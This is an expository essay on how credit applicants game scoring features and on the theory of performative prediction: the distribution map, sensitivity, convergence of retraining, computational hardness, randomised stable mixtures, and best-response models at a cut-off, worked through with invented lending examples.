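# Gaming of credit scores and whether populations respond smoothly to a decision rule

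## Credit scores, gaming and data that depend on the decision rule

A credit score is a number, computed from a person's borrowing history, that ranks how likely that person is to repay. Lenders use scores to decide whom to accept and what interest to charge. A better score is therefore worth money, and some applicants change what their record shows to get one. If enough of them do, the lender's next applications will no longer resemble those it used to build the score. Machine-learning researchers have developed a theory of this feedback, much of which assumes that a slight change in the decision rule only slightly changes the data from the population as a whole.

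### How lenders build a score and use it

Credit scores are calculated from credit records. In the United States, tens of thousands of firms voluntarily share information on their customers every month, mostly through three agencies (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion). Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Consumer Credit Reporting Data* that these records cover roughly nine in ten adults. A record lists a person's accounts and debts, any debts in collection, applications for credit, and public records such as bankruptcy.

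A scoring model works from features, which are summary facts drawn from the credit record. Commercial lenders and score vendors tend to keep their models private, but Federal Reserve staff built one for a study that Congress had ordered, and *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes how they did it. The staff began with about 300,000 TransUnion records from June 2003 and 312 ready-made features, such as the age of the oldest account or the number of serious delinquencies. They then classified people by their payments over the following 18 months. Anyone who fell 90 or more days behind on any account counted as bad, and anyone who kept paying and never fell even 30 days behind counted as good. The staff left the cases in between out of the estimation.

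They fitted three separate equations, known as scorecards. People with two or fewer accounts went on the "thin" scorecard. People with more accounts went on the "dirty" one if they had ever been 90 days late, had a public record such as a bankruptcy, or had more than $50 in collections. Everyone else went on the "clean" one. For each scorecard, an algorithm added features one at a time and stopped when another feature did too little to separate good payers from bad.

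Each feature enters the model as a step function. The model divides the feature's range into bands and awards the same points to every value within a band, and the points may only rise, or only fall, from one band to the next. In an invented example, an applicant earns 45 points for using 10 to 29 per cent of her card limit and 25 points for using 30 to 49 per cent. She gains 20 points by reducing her use from 31 to 29 per cent, but nothing more by reducing it to 11 per cent. The Fed's model also has a threshold in its sorting rule, where one extra dollar in collections can move a person from the clean equation to the dirty one.

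Finally, the staff converted the totals to percentile ranks, so a score of 25 means that a quarter of the sample scored 25 or less. A lender applies a cut-off to this score, say by accepting only applicants who score at least 40. An applicant at 39 then has a strong reason to raise their score by a point, while an applicant at 60 has no reason to do so unless the lender also ties the interest rate to the score.

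### What applicants can change, and whether it makes them safer

People can change some features much faster than others. An applicant can quickly lower their utilisation, which is the balance on cards and credit lines divided by the total limit. Lenders report monthly, so paying down a card can put a lower figure on file within weeks. The age of the oldest account rises only with time, unless the applicant pays to be added to somebody else's old card account, as some people do.

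The speed of a change is separate from whether it makes repayment more likely. Gaming is changing a feature to get a better decision without becoming more likely to repay, whereas improvement also makes repayment more likely. Suppose an applicant owes $4,500 on a card with a $10,000 limit. She borrows $2,000 from her brother, pays it onto the card, applies for a loan, and a month later draws on the card again to pay him back. This is gaming, because her utilisation was 25 per cent instead of 45 when she applied, but her total debt stayed the same. If she had paid the $2,000 out of her wages and kept the balance down, she would have had less debt and more financial slack, and would probably be a safer borrower.

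The lender sees 25 per cent either way. To know which change it is rewarding, it would have to know whether lowering utilisation causes people to repay, or whether people who repay merely tend to have low utilisation. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) prove in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem.

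Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, avoid this problem by assuming that the link between features and outcomes stays the same when people change their features. Under this assumption, an applicant who lowers her credit utilisation to 25 per cent will repay as often as people at 25 per cent always have. That may be about right if she paid down her balance from her wages, but it is wrong if she borrowed the money from her brother.

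Lenders can also make credit records less informative. When a lender pulls a report for an application, it may leave a "hard" or a "soft" inquiry. Only hard inquiries lower the applicant's score and are visible to other lenders. Gibbs and colleagues note that some lenders now advertise that they avoid hard inquiries, because customers want that, so other lenders lose information.

### Goodhart's law

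Economists distrust the assumption that an observed relationship will hold once policy relies on it, and this distrust comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable, which suggested that the Bank could control the money supply with interest rates alone. The Bank took this as one argument for dropping its direct controls on bank lending, which it did in 1971.

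It broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that bank lending and broad money (which includes interest-bearing deposits) grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain, while his equation for a narrower measure of money kept working. Similar equations were failing in most developed countries. He was intrigued that the worst failure was almost always in the measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In a footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, he joked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

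Goodhart's law is a narrower claim than its fame suggests. In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) points out that it concerns genuine regularities that hold only under the institutions in place when the data were collected. Goodhart later described his original statement as a throwaway remark based on limited empirical observation, in an account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018). The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is Strathern's 1997 restatement.

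Goodhart's explanation for the British case looks a lot like the brother's loan. Once free of controls, banks competed so hard for deposits that some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again. These deposits raised the measured money supply, although nobody meant to spend them. This is profitable only when the deposit rate exceeds the borrower's loan rate, so a small change in rates could in principle start or stop it. But Goodhart's sentence contains no quantities, so we can't tell from it whether damage to a regularity grows gradually with the pressure on it, or stays at zero until some point and then becomes large.

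### A game in two moves

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, formalized the problem so that one can prove results about it. In their running example, a school might use the number of books in applicants' homes to decide admission, because pupils from homes with many books do better at school. Parents might then buy books that nobody reads. The paper mentions credit scoring as an industry where people defend secrecy as a protection against gaming. Hardt and colleagues think secrecy is a weak defence, since details leak and outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. Their model assumes that everyone knows the rule.

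The game applies directly to lending. Each applicant has features x and a true type h(x), which is +1 for people the lender would want and −1 for the others. The lender moves first and publishes a rule f, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to each possible set of features. The applicant then makes her best response, which is to report the features y that maximise f(y) − c(x, y), where c(x, y) is the cost of reporting y when her original features are x. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 1 − (−1) = 2 to her, so she moves only if some accepted y has a cost below 2, and she picks the one with the lowest cost. The lender's payoff is the share of applicants for whom its decision matches their true type. Since that type depends on the original x, a move doesn't change it, and every move in this model is gaming by definition.

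Suppose a lender looks only at credit utilisation and wants to accept exactly the people whose true utilisation is below 30 per cent. Each percentage point of reduction costs an applicant 0.1, and approval is worth 2, so a reduction is worthwhile only if it is under 20 points. If the lender publishes a limit of 30, everybody below 50 gets in; somebody at 45, for example, reports 30 at a cost of 1.5. If it publishes a limit of 10, only people below 30 find it worthwhile to meet the limit, so the lender accepts exactly the group it wanted.

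Hardt and colleagues prove that a shift of this kind comes close to the best possible result for a broad class of costs they call separable. With these costs, the cost of a move is roughly the value of the end point minus the value of the starting point. They also give an efficient way to learn the shift from examples. For general costs, even closely approximating the best rule is computationally intractable (NP-hard). In their one experiment, they simulated gaming on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. The shifted classifier beat a standard one even when the gaming was slight and the assumed costs were somewhat wrong.

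This accuracy burdens honest applicants. In the example, someone at 25 per cent, whom the lender wants, has to spend 1.5 to prove it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) proves a general trade-off between the institution's accuracy and the burden on individuals, and uses data on FICO scores (a widely used American credit score) to illustrate how that burden can fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group.

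### The distribution map

All of this assumes applicants who know the rule, know their costs and do the sum correctly. Drusvyatskiy and Xiao (2020), in *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions*, think real people are unlikely to behave that way. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, had already proposed a description that does without the motives. Write θ for the numbers that define a model: the points on a scorecard, or simply the cut-off. Then D(θ) is the distribution of data, features and outcomes together, that appears once the lender has put θ into use. In symbols,

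D : Θ → Δ(X × Y),

where Θ is the set of models the lender could choose, X the possible features, Y the possible outcomes, and Δ(X × Y) the set of probability distributions over pairs of the two. The function D is called the distribution map. It takes in a model and gives back a population. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, stress that the definition commits nobody to a mechanism. It does require that the same model always produce the same distribution, whatever the lender did before, which is a strong simplification for a market in which people learn.

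In another invented example with the same costs, a lender has 100 applicants, and θ is the highest utilisation it will accept.

| Applicants | True utilisation | Reported when θ = 30 | Reported when θ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 20 | 28% | 28% | 25% |
| 20 | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| 20 | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The third column is the feature part of D(30) and the fourth is that of D(25). When the lender tightens the limit, the people at 28 per cent lower their reported utilisation by three points so that they still qualify. The people at 47 per cent would now have to spend 2.2 to get something worth 2, so they report their true utilisation. As a result, average reported utilisation rises from 31.6 to 34.4 per cent even though the lender lowered the limit. A lender using only the first batch of data would have expected the tighter rule to admit 40 people, but it admits 60.

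Gaming is one of several things that can change D(θ). In Perdomo and colleagues' example, a bank charges a risky-looking customer more interest, and the extra interest makes default more likely, which changes the outcome but not the features. Loans also affect later scores. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes the average change in a borrower's score as c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)), where ρ(x) is the chance that somebody with score x repays, c₊ is the effect of a repaid loan on the score and c₋ is the effect of a default. A lender that moves its cut-off changes who gets a loan, and so changes later scores even if nobody manipulates anything. If credit data shift after a rule changes, D(θ) has therefore changed, but further evidence is needed to show that gaming was the cause.

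A decision rule can also change who applies. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates a lending market in which the deployed model, with parameter θ, alters the mix of borrowers. A riskier group makes up a share a(θ) = 0.8σ(κ(θ − b)) of the total, where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve and κ is a constant that sets its steepness. That share can change by at most 0.2κ per unit of θ. The response is smooth only because the simulation assumes this formula, and a large enough κ would make it close to a sudden jump.

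### A little change in the rule

The table also hides a sudden jump. At a limit of 27.1 per cent, the twenty people at 47 can qualify at a cost of 1.99, and they do. At a limit of 27 per cent, the cost is exactly 2 and they stay at 47. A change of a tenth of a point in the limit therefore shifts a fifth of the applicants by about twenty points. The jump is this large because all twenty people start at the same point and face the same costs. If their starting points or costs varied, the same change in the limit would affect only a few of them.

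Whether responses jump mattered to theorists long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the issue to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a published forecast can come true even though people react to it. Suppose the forecast and the outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1, and R(x) is the outcome when the forecast is x. If R is continuous, some forecast must equal its own outcome, because the graph of R crosses the unit square from left to right without a break and so must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. If R jumps, such a forecast may not exist. For example, if the outcome is 0.8 after any forecast below 0.5 and 0.2 after any other, no forecast is correct.

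Perdomo and colleagues need a stronger assumption for lenders who keep refitting their models. Their proof that refitting settles down requires a fairly tight limit on how far D(θ) moves per unit change in θ. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt show in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that perfectly informed, rational applicants produce discontinuities in the aggregate response, but add that such discontinuities often do not appear in real data. Whether a small change in a lender's rule produces only a small change in the data is therefore largely an empirical question.

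## What the theory of retraining assumes about the population's response

Lenders periodically refit their models on recent applicants. If applicants respond to each new model, the data change after every refit, and the lender may have to keep refitting indefinitely. Stating the limit that Perdomo and colleagues place on this change requires a measure of how far apart two populations are.

### Earth mover's distance and sensitivity

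Picture two distributions as two heaps of earth of equal weight. Reshaping one heap into the other takes work, which is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. The earth mover's distance is the least work that will do the job. In symbols,

W₁(P, Q) = min E‖z − z′‖,

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing cases z from P with cases z′ from Q.

In the previous section's example, a lender with 100 invented applicants lowered its utilisation limit from 30 to 25 per cent. Twenty applicants went from reporting 28 per cent to reporting 25, a move of 3 points, and another twenty went from 30 to 47, a move of 17 points. No other pairing of the old and new reported values gives a smaller average move, so the distance between the two populations is 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 17 = 4 points.

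A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of parameters. The inequality has to hold for every pair of models, including pairs that are arbitrarily close together. In the example, the population moved only 0.8 points for each point of change in the limit between 30 and 25. But the people at 47 per cent give up when the limit falls to 27, so the populations at 27 and at a slightly higher limit are still 4 points apart. For a difference of 0.1 in the limit, ε would have to be at least 40, and for a difference of 0.01 at least 400, so no finite ε is large enough for every pair.

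Sensitivity is also a stricter condition than continuity. A response that grows like the square root of θ is continuous but not sensitive in this sense, because its slope grows without bound near zero. The value of ε depends on the units of the features and parameters, so comparing ε across scorecards makes little sense.

### Stable and optimal models

Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a case z, for example the squared error of its prediction. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the population that it brings about:

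PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The parameter θ appears in both the loss and the distribution. A performatively optimal model, θ_PO, minimises this risk as θ varies in both. A performatively stable model, θ_PS, minimises the average loss on the fixed distribution D(θ_PS), so a lender that deploys it and then refits gets the same model back.

In Hardt and colleagues' game, the lender's best opening move is an optimal model. The 10 per cent utilisation limit in the earlier example was optimal in this sense because the lender foresaw the response and made no mistakes. Stability requires no foresight, and a lender can check it from its own files by refitting the model on current applicants and seeing whether it changes. To check optimality, the lender would have to know how applicants would behave under models it has never used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to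 an echo chamber because the data it produces give no reason to change it, even if a better model exists.

They also point out that a model can achieve low performative risk by fitting the present population well, which they call learning, or by shifting the population to one that is easier to predict, which they call steering.

### Why retraining settles down

Write G(θ) for the model that best fits D(θ). Repeated retraining is then the sequence θ₁ = G(θ₀), θ₂ = G(θ₁), and so on. Perdomo and colleagues impose two conditions on the loss:

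- It is γ-strongly convex: as a function of θ, it curves upwards at least as sharply as the parabola (γ/2)θ².
- It is β-smooth: its slope in θ changes by at most β when the data, or θ itself, change by one unit.

For the squared loss (y − θ)², the slope is 2(θ − y), so β and γ are both 2. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if D is ε-sensitive and ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, exactly one stable model exists, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point.

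To see why, imagine two lenders who deploy different models, θ and φ, to identical populations and then refit.

1. The second lender's new model, G(φ), is the best fit to D(φ). On that population the average slope of the loss at G(φ) is therefore zero. (If the best fit lies at the edge of the permitted range, the slope may point outwards, but the argument still goes through.)
2. Now evaluate the slope at the same point, G(φ), on the first lender's population. The two populations are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart, and each unit of movement in the data changes the slope by at most β. So the slope is at most εβ‖θ − φ‖.
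3. On the first lender's population the best fit is G(θ). Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its slope at a distance r from the minimum is at least γr. So the slope at G(φ) is at least γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖.
4. Together these give γ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ εβ‖θ − φ‖, or

‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − φ‖.

If ρ is below 1, refitting brings any two models closer together. There can't be two stable models, because refitting would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer. Successive steps of retraining shrink at least as fast as the powers of ρ, so the sequence converges to the stable model. The proof uses the population's behaviour only at step 2, and that step doesn't depend on why people respond.

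Perdomo and colleagues use a model with a single parameter to show that the threshold of 1 is exact. In a lending version of that model, a lender predicts that each borrower will miss θ payments a year and charges more interest when θ is higher. As a result, every borrower actually misses 1 + εθ payments. With squared loss, the best refit is the number of missed payments just observed, and ρ equals ε.

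| Refits so far | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.71 | 3 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 3.44 | 4 | 8.13 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 4.10 | 5 | 13.19 |
| Stable model | 2 | 10 | none | −2 |

At ε = 0.5 the error halves with each refit, and eight refits bring the model within 0.01 of the stable value. At ε = 0.9 the theorem still applies, but the same accuracy takes 66 refits, which is more than sixteen years for a lender that refits every quarter. At ε = 1.5 the equation θ = 1 + 1.5θ has the solution −2, but the number of missed payments can't be negative, and retraining moves away from −2 anyway. None of these responses contains a jump, so retraining fails in the last two columns only because the response is too strong.

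Whether retraining settles also depends on the loss. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the linear loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and every outcome y equals εθ. If a lender starts at θ = 0.01, the outcomes are slightly positive, and retraining moves θ to −1. The outcomes then turn negative, so the next retraining moves θ to 1, and the model alternates between −1 and 1 forever. This happens however small ε is, even though the model at θ = 0 is stable.

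Logistic regression, a standard way to predict default, is strongly convex only if the lender adds a penalty on large coefficients. A heavier penalty raises γ, so a heavy enough penalty could in principle push ρ below 1. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that a penalty that heavy may eliminate the equilibria worth finding.

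The theorem also assumes that the lender sees the whole distribution D(θ), whereas real lenders see a sample. Perdomo and colleagues prove a weaker result for samples. If ρ is below one half, retraining reaches a small neighbourhood of the stable model with high probability, but the sample it needs grows exponentially with the number of features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a proof that gradient methods, which adjust the model a little at each update, converge whenever ρ is below 1, even with a single new case per update.

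### A prediction that partly fulfils itself

A second example from Perdomo and colleagues separates stable from optimal models. They describe it as a biased coin, but it works just as well with borrowers. Let X be +1 for people with a long credit history and −1 for people with a short one, in any proportion. The lender predicts that a person will repay with probability ½ + θX. People who get a better prediction get cheaper loans, which makes repayment easier, so the true probability is

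½ + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the difference that credit history makes by itself, and ε is the strength of the feedback.

Suppose the lender has deployed some θ and refits with squared loss. The best fit to the resulting data is μ + εθ. A stable model has to reproduce itself, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives

θ_PS = μ/(1 − ε).

To find the optimal model, write out the performative risk. The expected squared error is the variance of the outcome plus the square of the gap between the true and the predicted probability. With a = μ + εθ, the variance is ¼ − a² and the squared gap is (a − θ)². Their sum simplifies to

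PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

and its minimum is at

θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε).

Let μ and ε both be 0.2. A lender that ignores the feedback would choose θ = 0.2. If it then retrains repeatedly, θ moves to 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, approaching the stable value of 0.25. At 0.25, the lender predicts repayment rates of 75 and 25 per cent for the two groups and observes those same rates.

At the optimal value, 0.33, the lender predicts 83 and 17 per cent for the two groups and observes about 77 and 23. Its predictions are wrong for both groups, but its risk is 0.183 instead of 0.188, because the exaggeration moves the two groups' outcomes further apart and makes each person's outcome easier to predict. This steering lowers the lender's loss, but it makes borrowers with short histories less likely to repay than they would be under the stable model.

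The stable and optimal models differ little in risk here. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two are always at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the maximum change in the loss per unit change in the data, but L can be so large that the bound rules nothing out. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case where retraining converges to the worst possible model. All the data lie at z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Set β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, which satisfies the condition of the convergence theorem, and let θ range from −1 to 1. Each refit multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model converges to the only stable value, zero. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero, so every refit from a nonzero θ makes the lender worse off.

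### When the response jumps

Now let θ be a single prediction between 0 and 1, again with squared loss. All data points equal 0 if θ exceeds ½ and 1 otherwise. A lender that starts at 0.3 observes only ones and refits to 1. It then observes only zeros and refits to 0, after which it observes only ones again, so the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Perdomo and colleagues introduced this example, with a slightly different rule for θ = ½.

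No stable model exists, because every refit returns either 0 or 1, and refitting after deploying either one gives the other. The optimal prediction is ½, with a loss of ¼, because every other prediction is further from the outcome it causes. But a lender that deploys ½ observes only ones, so refitting moves its prediction to 1.

Suppose a steep slope replaces the jump, so that the outcome stays at 1 until θ reaches 0.4, falls in a straight line to 0 at θ = 0.6, and stays there. This response is continuous, with ε = 5, and ½ is now a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model always exists if D is ε-sensitive for some finite ε, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters lie in a closed and bounded range. But retraining can still fail to reach a stable model. A lender that starts at 0.51 refits to 0.45, then to 0.75, then to 0, and then alternates between 0 and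 1 as before.

In a finite sample of real data, a jump in the population's response is hard to tell apart from a very steep slope. The difference can determine whether a stable model exists, but it doesn't affect whether the convergence theorem applies, because both violate the theorem's condition.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) think that discontinuities in real responses are common wherever people act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold. Their companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), makes the stronger claim that the distribution map D is discontinuous whenever this happens, for instance when doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level.

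That seems too strong. A patient's outcome may well jump when her prediction crosses the level, but D describes the whole population and jumps only when many people have the same prediction, like the twenty applicants at 47 per cent. Banded scorecards give many people the same score, so this could happen in lending.

### The difficulty of finding a stable model

If ρ exceeds 1, retraining may move away from a stable model even when one exists. Another procedure might still find it, but Anagnostides and colleagues show that the problem is PPAD-complete, so there is probably no efficient procedure that works in general.

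PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but one that may be hard to find. The standard picture is a network of arrows in which each point has at most one arrow coming in and one going out. Such a network contains only separate lines and closed loops, so if we are given one end of a line, another end must exist. But the network may have astronomically many points, and we have only a rule for computing the neighbours of any given point. Nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to find another end in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. PPAD contains every problem that can be translated into this form, and a PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any of them. The best-known example is computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game, which is a set of strategies where no player gains by changing strategy alone.

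In the hard cases of Anagnostides and colleagues, the loss is quadratic, the parameters only have to stay between 0 and 1, and the response is smooth because it is a straight-line function of the parameters. The problem still becomes hard almost as soon as ρ passes 1, although the exact point depends on the accuracy required. For an accuracy of δ, the problem is already PPAD-hard among cases with ρ up to about 1 + 68δ. Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for a much narrower band above 1, whose width shrinks with the fourth power of δ.

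They also prove a limit that does not depend on any unproven conjecture. For some populations, any method that learns only by deploying a model and observing the best refit needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. This holds even for finding an approximate answer and even when ρ is barely above 1.

These are worst cases, and they need several parameters. If the response is continuous, a lender that sets a single number between 0 and 1 can deploy the midpoint and see whether the refit is higher or lower. A stable value must lie on that side, so each attempt halves the range. It is also unclear whether gaming alone produces hard cases. Anagnostides and colleagues prove hardness for a version of strategic classification where the lender also controls the cost of gaming, for example through audits and penalties. They leave open whether the ordinary version,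 where costs are fixed, is also hard, and suspect that it may be easier.

### Randomising between models

All of these negative results concern a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo avoid them by letting the lender choose at random among several models. Such a mixture is stable to within δ if its average loss, with each model evaluated on the population it produces, is at most δ higher than the loss of the best single model on the same pooled data. They can always find such a mixture if the loss is convex and bounded, and they assume nothing about D.

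The method comes from online learning, where an algorithm makes a sequence of choices and learns the loss after each one. In round t the lender deploys θ_t, observes a case z_t from D(θ_t) and incurs the loss ℓ(z_t; θ_t). After T rounds its regret is

Σ ℓ(z_t; θ_t) − min_θ Σ ℓ(z_t; θ),

which is how much more it lost than the best fixed model would have lost on the same cases. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, so that regret per round goes to zero. Several simple algorithms achieve this against any sequence of losses, even if an opponent chooses each loss after seeing θ_t. Applicants who respond to the model, however abruptly, can't do more damage than such an opponent. Now give each of the T deployed models equal weight. The regret per round is then the amount by which this mixture falls short of stability, apart from sampling noise that averages out.

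With a strongly convex loss, one such algorithm is to refit on all the data collected so far instead of the latest batch alone. In the example with the jump, a lender that starts at 0 and refits in this way deploys

0, 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½, 4/7, …

Half the time it is at ½, and the other half it is above ½ by a shrinking margin.

This sequence approaches a mixture with half the weight on 0.50 and half on 0.51. When the lender draws 0.50, the data lie at 1 and the loss is 0.25. When it draws 0.51, the data lie at 0 and the loss is 0.2601, so the average loss is 0.25505. The pooled data are half ones and half zeros, so the best single prediction is 0.50, which has a loss of 0.25. The mixture is therefore within about 0.005 of stability, and moving the second model closer to 0.50 makes the gap as small as one likes.

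The gap never quite reaches zero. If every model in the mixture is at ½ or below, all the data lie at 1, and a prediction of 1 would have been perfect. If some models are above ½, the mixture's average loss is more than 0.25, while the loss of a constant prediction of ½ is exactly 0.25. Farina and Perdomo prove that exact stability can be impossible in a similar example. They also show that the loss has to be convex, by constructing a non-convex loss for which every mixture misses stability by at least ¼.

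Each round of learning requires deploying a new model, which is often the expensive part. The companion paper therefore gives a different algorithm that repeatedly narrows the range of candidate models. For d parameters and an accuracy of δ, it needs roughly d log(1/δ) deployments, and the resulting mixture contains about that many models. If the old assumptions hold, with ρ at most 1, the lender can average the mixture's parameters to get a single, equally stable model. Averaging fails in the example with the jump, because the average of 0.50 and 0.51 is 0.505, and a lender that deploys 0.505 observes only zeros.

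A lender whose applicants respond sharply must therefore keep randomising, and two people with identical records may get different answers. Gaming complicates this, because D(θ) describes how people respond to the model the lender has drawn. An applicant who wants to pay down her card before she applies has to know which model that is. The lender could draw a model each quarter and publish it. If it drew one only after she had applied, she would respond to the probability of each model being drawn, and D(θ) would no longer describe the data. Farina and Perdomo have a version of their theorem in which the data may depend on every model deployed so far, but it covers only the sequence of models the lender has actually used and does not supply a mixture that the lender could keep using.

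A stable mixture may also be inaccurate. In the example with the jump, each model's prediction is wrong by about a half, even though the outcome is certain once the lender has drawn a model. No single model does better there. In Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic's example, however, a mixture that puts all its weight on zero is perfectly stable and has the highest possible risk.

Stability also doesn't stop gaming. Suppose that all applicants borrow from relatives to cut their reported utilisation by 20 points, whatever model the lender uses. The lender refits once, shifts its bands by 20 points and has a stable model. Every applicant is still gaming, but ε is zero because their behaviour doesn't depend on θ.

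## What fully informed, rational applicants would do at a cut-off

The retraining theorem puts a condition on how the whole population responds but doesn't specify why people respond. Strategic classification instead assumes something about each applicant and derives D(θ) from that. The usual assumption is the best response from Hardt and colleagues' game, in which applicants know the rule and their own costs and choose whatever leaves them best off. Podimata (2025) finds in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* that the vast majority of the literature relies on this assumption.

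### Why applicants stop exactly at the cut-off

Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant whose true score is x, and reporting x′ instead costs her c(x, x′). Jagadeesan and colleagues assume only that this cost is continuous, is zero when x′ = x, and increases as x′ moves further from x in either direction.

An applicant who already qualifies stays where she is, because any change would cost something and gain her nothing. An applicant below the cut-off gains nothing from a change that leaves her below it, and going past it costs more than stopping at it, for the same loan. So she moves exactly to the cut-off if that costs less than 1, and otherwise stays where she is. The argument also works with several features, with the boundary between accepted and rejected combinations in place of the cut-off.

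This behaviour depends on the benefit being all or nothing. Podimata contrasts it with models in which applicants value the score itself. Suppose each extra point saves an applicant b in interest, and raising her score by m points costs her m²/(2k), where k is a constant. Her best rise is then m = kb, whatever her starting score. Every score rises by the same amount, without bunching, and a small change in b moves each score only slightly. Perdomo and colleagues use a many-feature version of this model in a credit simulation, and their D(θ) meets the sensitivity condition by construction. Fully informed, rational applicants can therefore respond smoothly if the lender rewards every point.

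### The spike and the gap

Suppose true scores are spread continuously, so that no positive share of people has exactly the same score. By Jagadeesan and colleagues' Proposition 1, best-responding applicants then either leave the distribution of scores as it was or make it discontinuous. If a positive share of them respond to a cut-off, they all land exactly on it and create a point mass. They come from just below the cut-off, where crossing takes the least effort, so that region is left empty.

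In an invented example, true scores are uniform between 0 and 1. Approval is worth 1 to each applicant, and raising a score by 0.1 costs 0.5, so applicants will raise their scores by at most 0.2. The lender sets a cut-off of 0.6. Everyone between 0.4 and 0.6 moves to 0.6, so a fifth of all applicants report exactly 0.6 and nobody reports a score from 0.4 up to 0.6. Everyone else reports their true score.

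Applicants' costs surely vary, which shrinks the spike and partly fills the gap but removes neither. As Jagadeesan and colleagues point out, an applicant's costs affect only whether she moves, and if she does, she still moves to the cut-off. If the furthest that people will go varies evenly between 0 and 0.2, the spike halves to a tenth of the applicants, and the density in the gap falls steadily from its normal level at 0.4 to zero at 0.6. Jagadeesan and colleagues' claim that a region of zero density survives varied costs is therefore slightly too strong, since it holds only if everyone is willing to move at least some minimum distance.

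Suppose instead that applicants respond only approximately, settling for any choice within 0.25 of the best they could do. They may now overshoot the cut-off by up to 0.05, which spreads out the spike. But someone at 0.59 who stayed put would forgo almost the whole value of the loan, so she still crosses, and nobody ends up between 0.45 and 0.6.

Jagadeesan and colleagues count all this against the model. They cite American credit scores, Yelp ratings, school exams and a field experiment in Kenya as cases where people don't respond as neatly as the model predicts.

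### Three meanings of smoothness

Proposition 1 concerns the distribution of scores under one fixed cut-off. Whether that distribution jumps when the lender changes the cut-off is another matter. Suppose the lender in the example raises it from 0.6 to 0.6 + h, where h is at most 0.2. Three groups change what they report:

- People with true scores between 0.4 and 0.4 + h can no longer afford to cross. They are a share h of the applicants, and they fall back by 0.2 − h/2 on average.
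- People between 0.4 + h and 0.6, a share of 0.2 − h, go up by a further h.
- People between 0.6 and 0.6 + h used to qualify without effort. They are a share h, and they now move up by h/2 on average.

The total movement is

h(0.2 − h/2) + (0.2 − h)h + h²/2 = 2(0.2)h − h².

No other pairing of the old and new reports gives a smaller figure, so this is the earth mover's distance. It never exceeds 0.4h, so the sensitivity condition holds with ε = 0.4. Despite the spike and the gap, the population moves smoothly with the rule in the sense the retraining theorem needs. Unlike the twenty applicants at 47 per cent utilisation, these applicants start from different places, so they don't all give up at once. If costs fell by half, applicants would move by up to 0.4 and ε would double.

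The same response is discontinuous in total variation distance, although it is continuous in earth mover's distance. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the shares they assign to any one set of outcomes. It depends on how many people would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, but not on how far. A fifth of applicants report exactly 0.6 when the cut-off is 0.6, and none do when it is 0.6 + h, so the distance is at least 0.2 (exactly 0.2 + h) however small h is.

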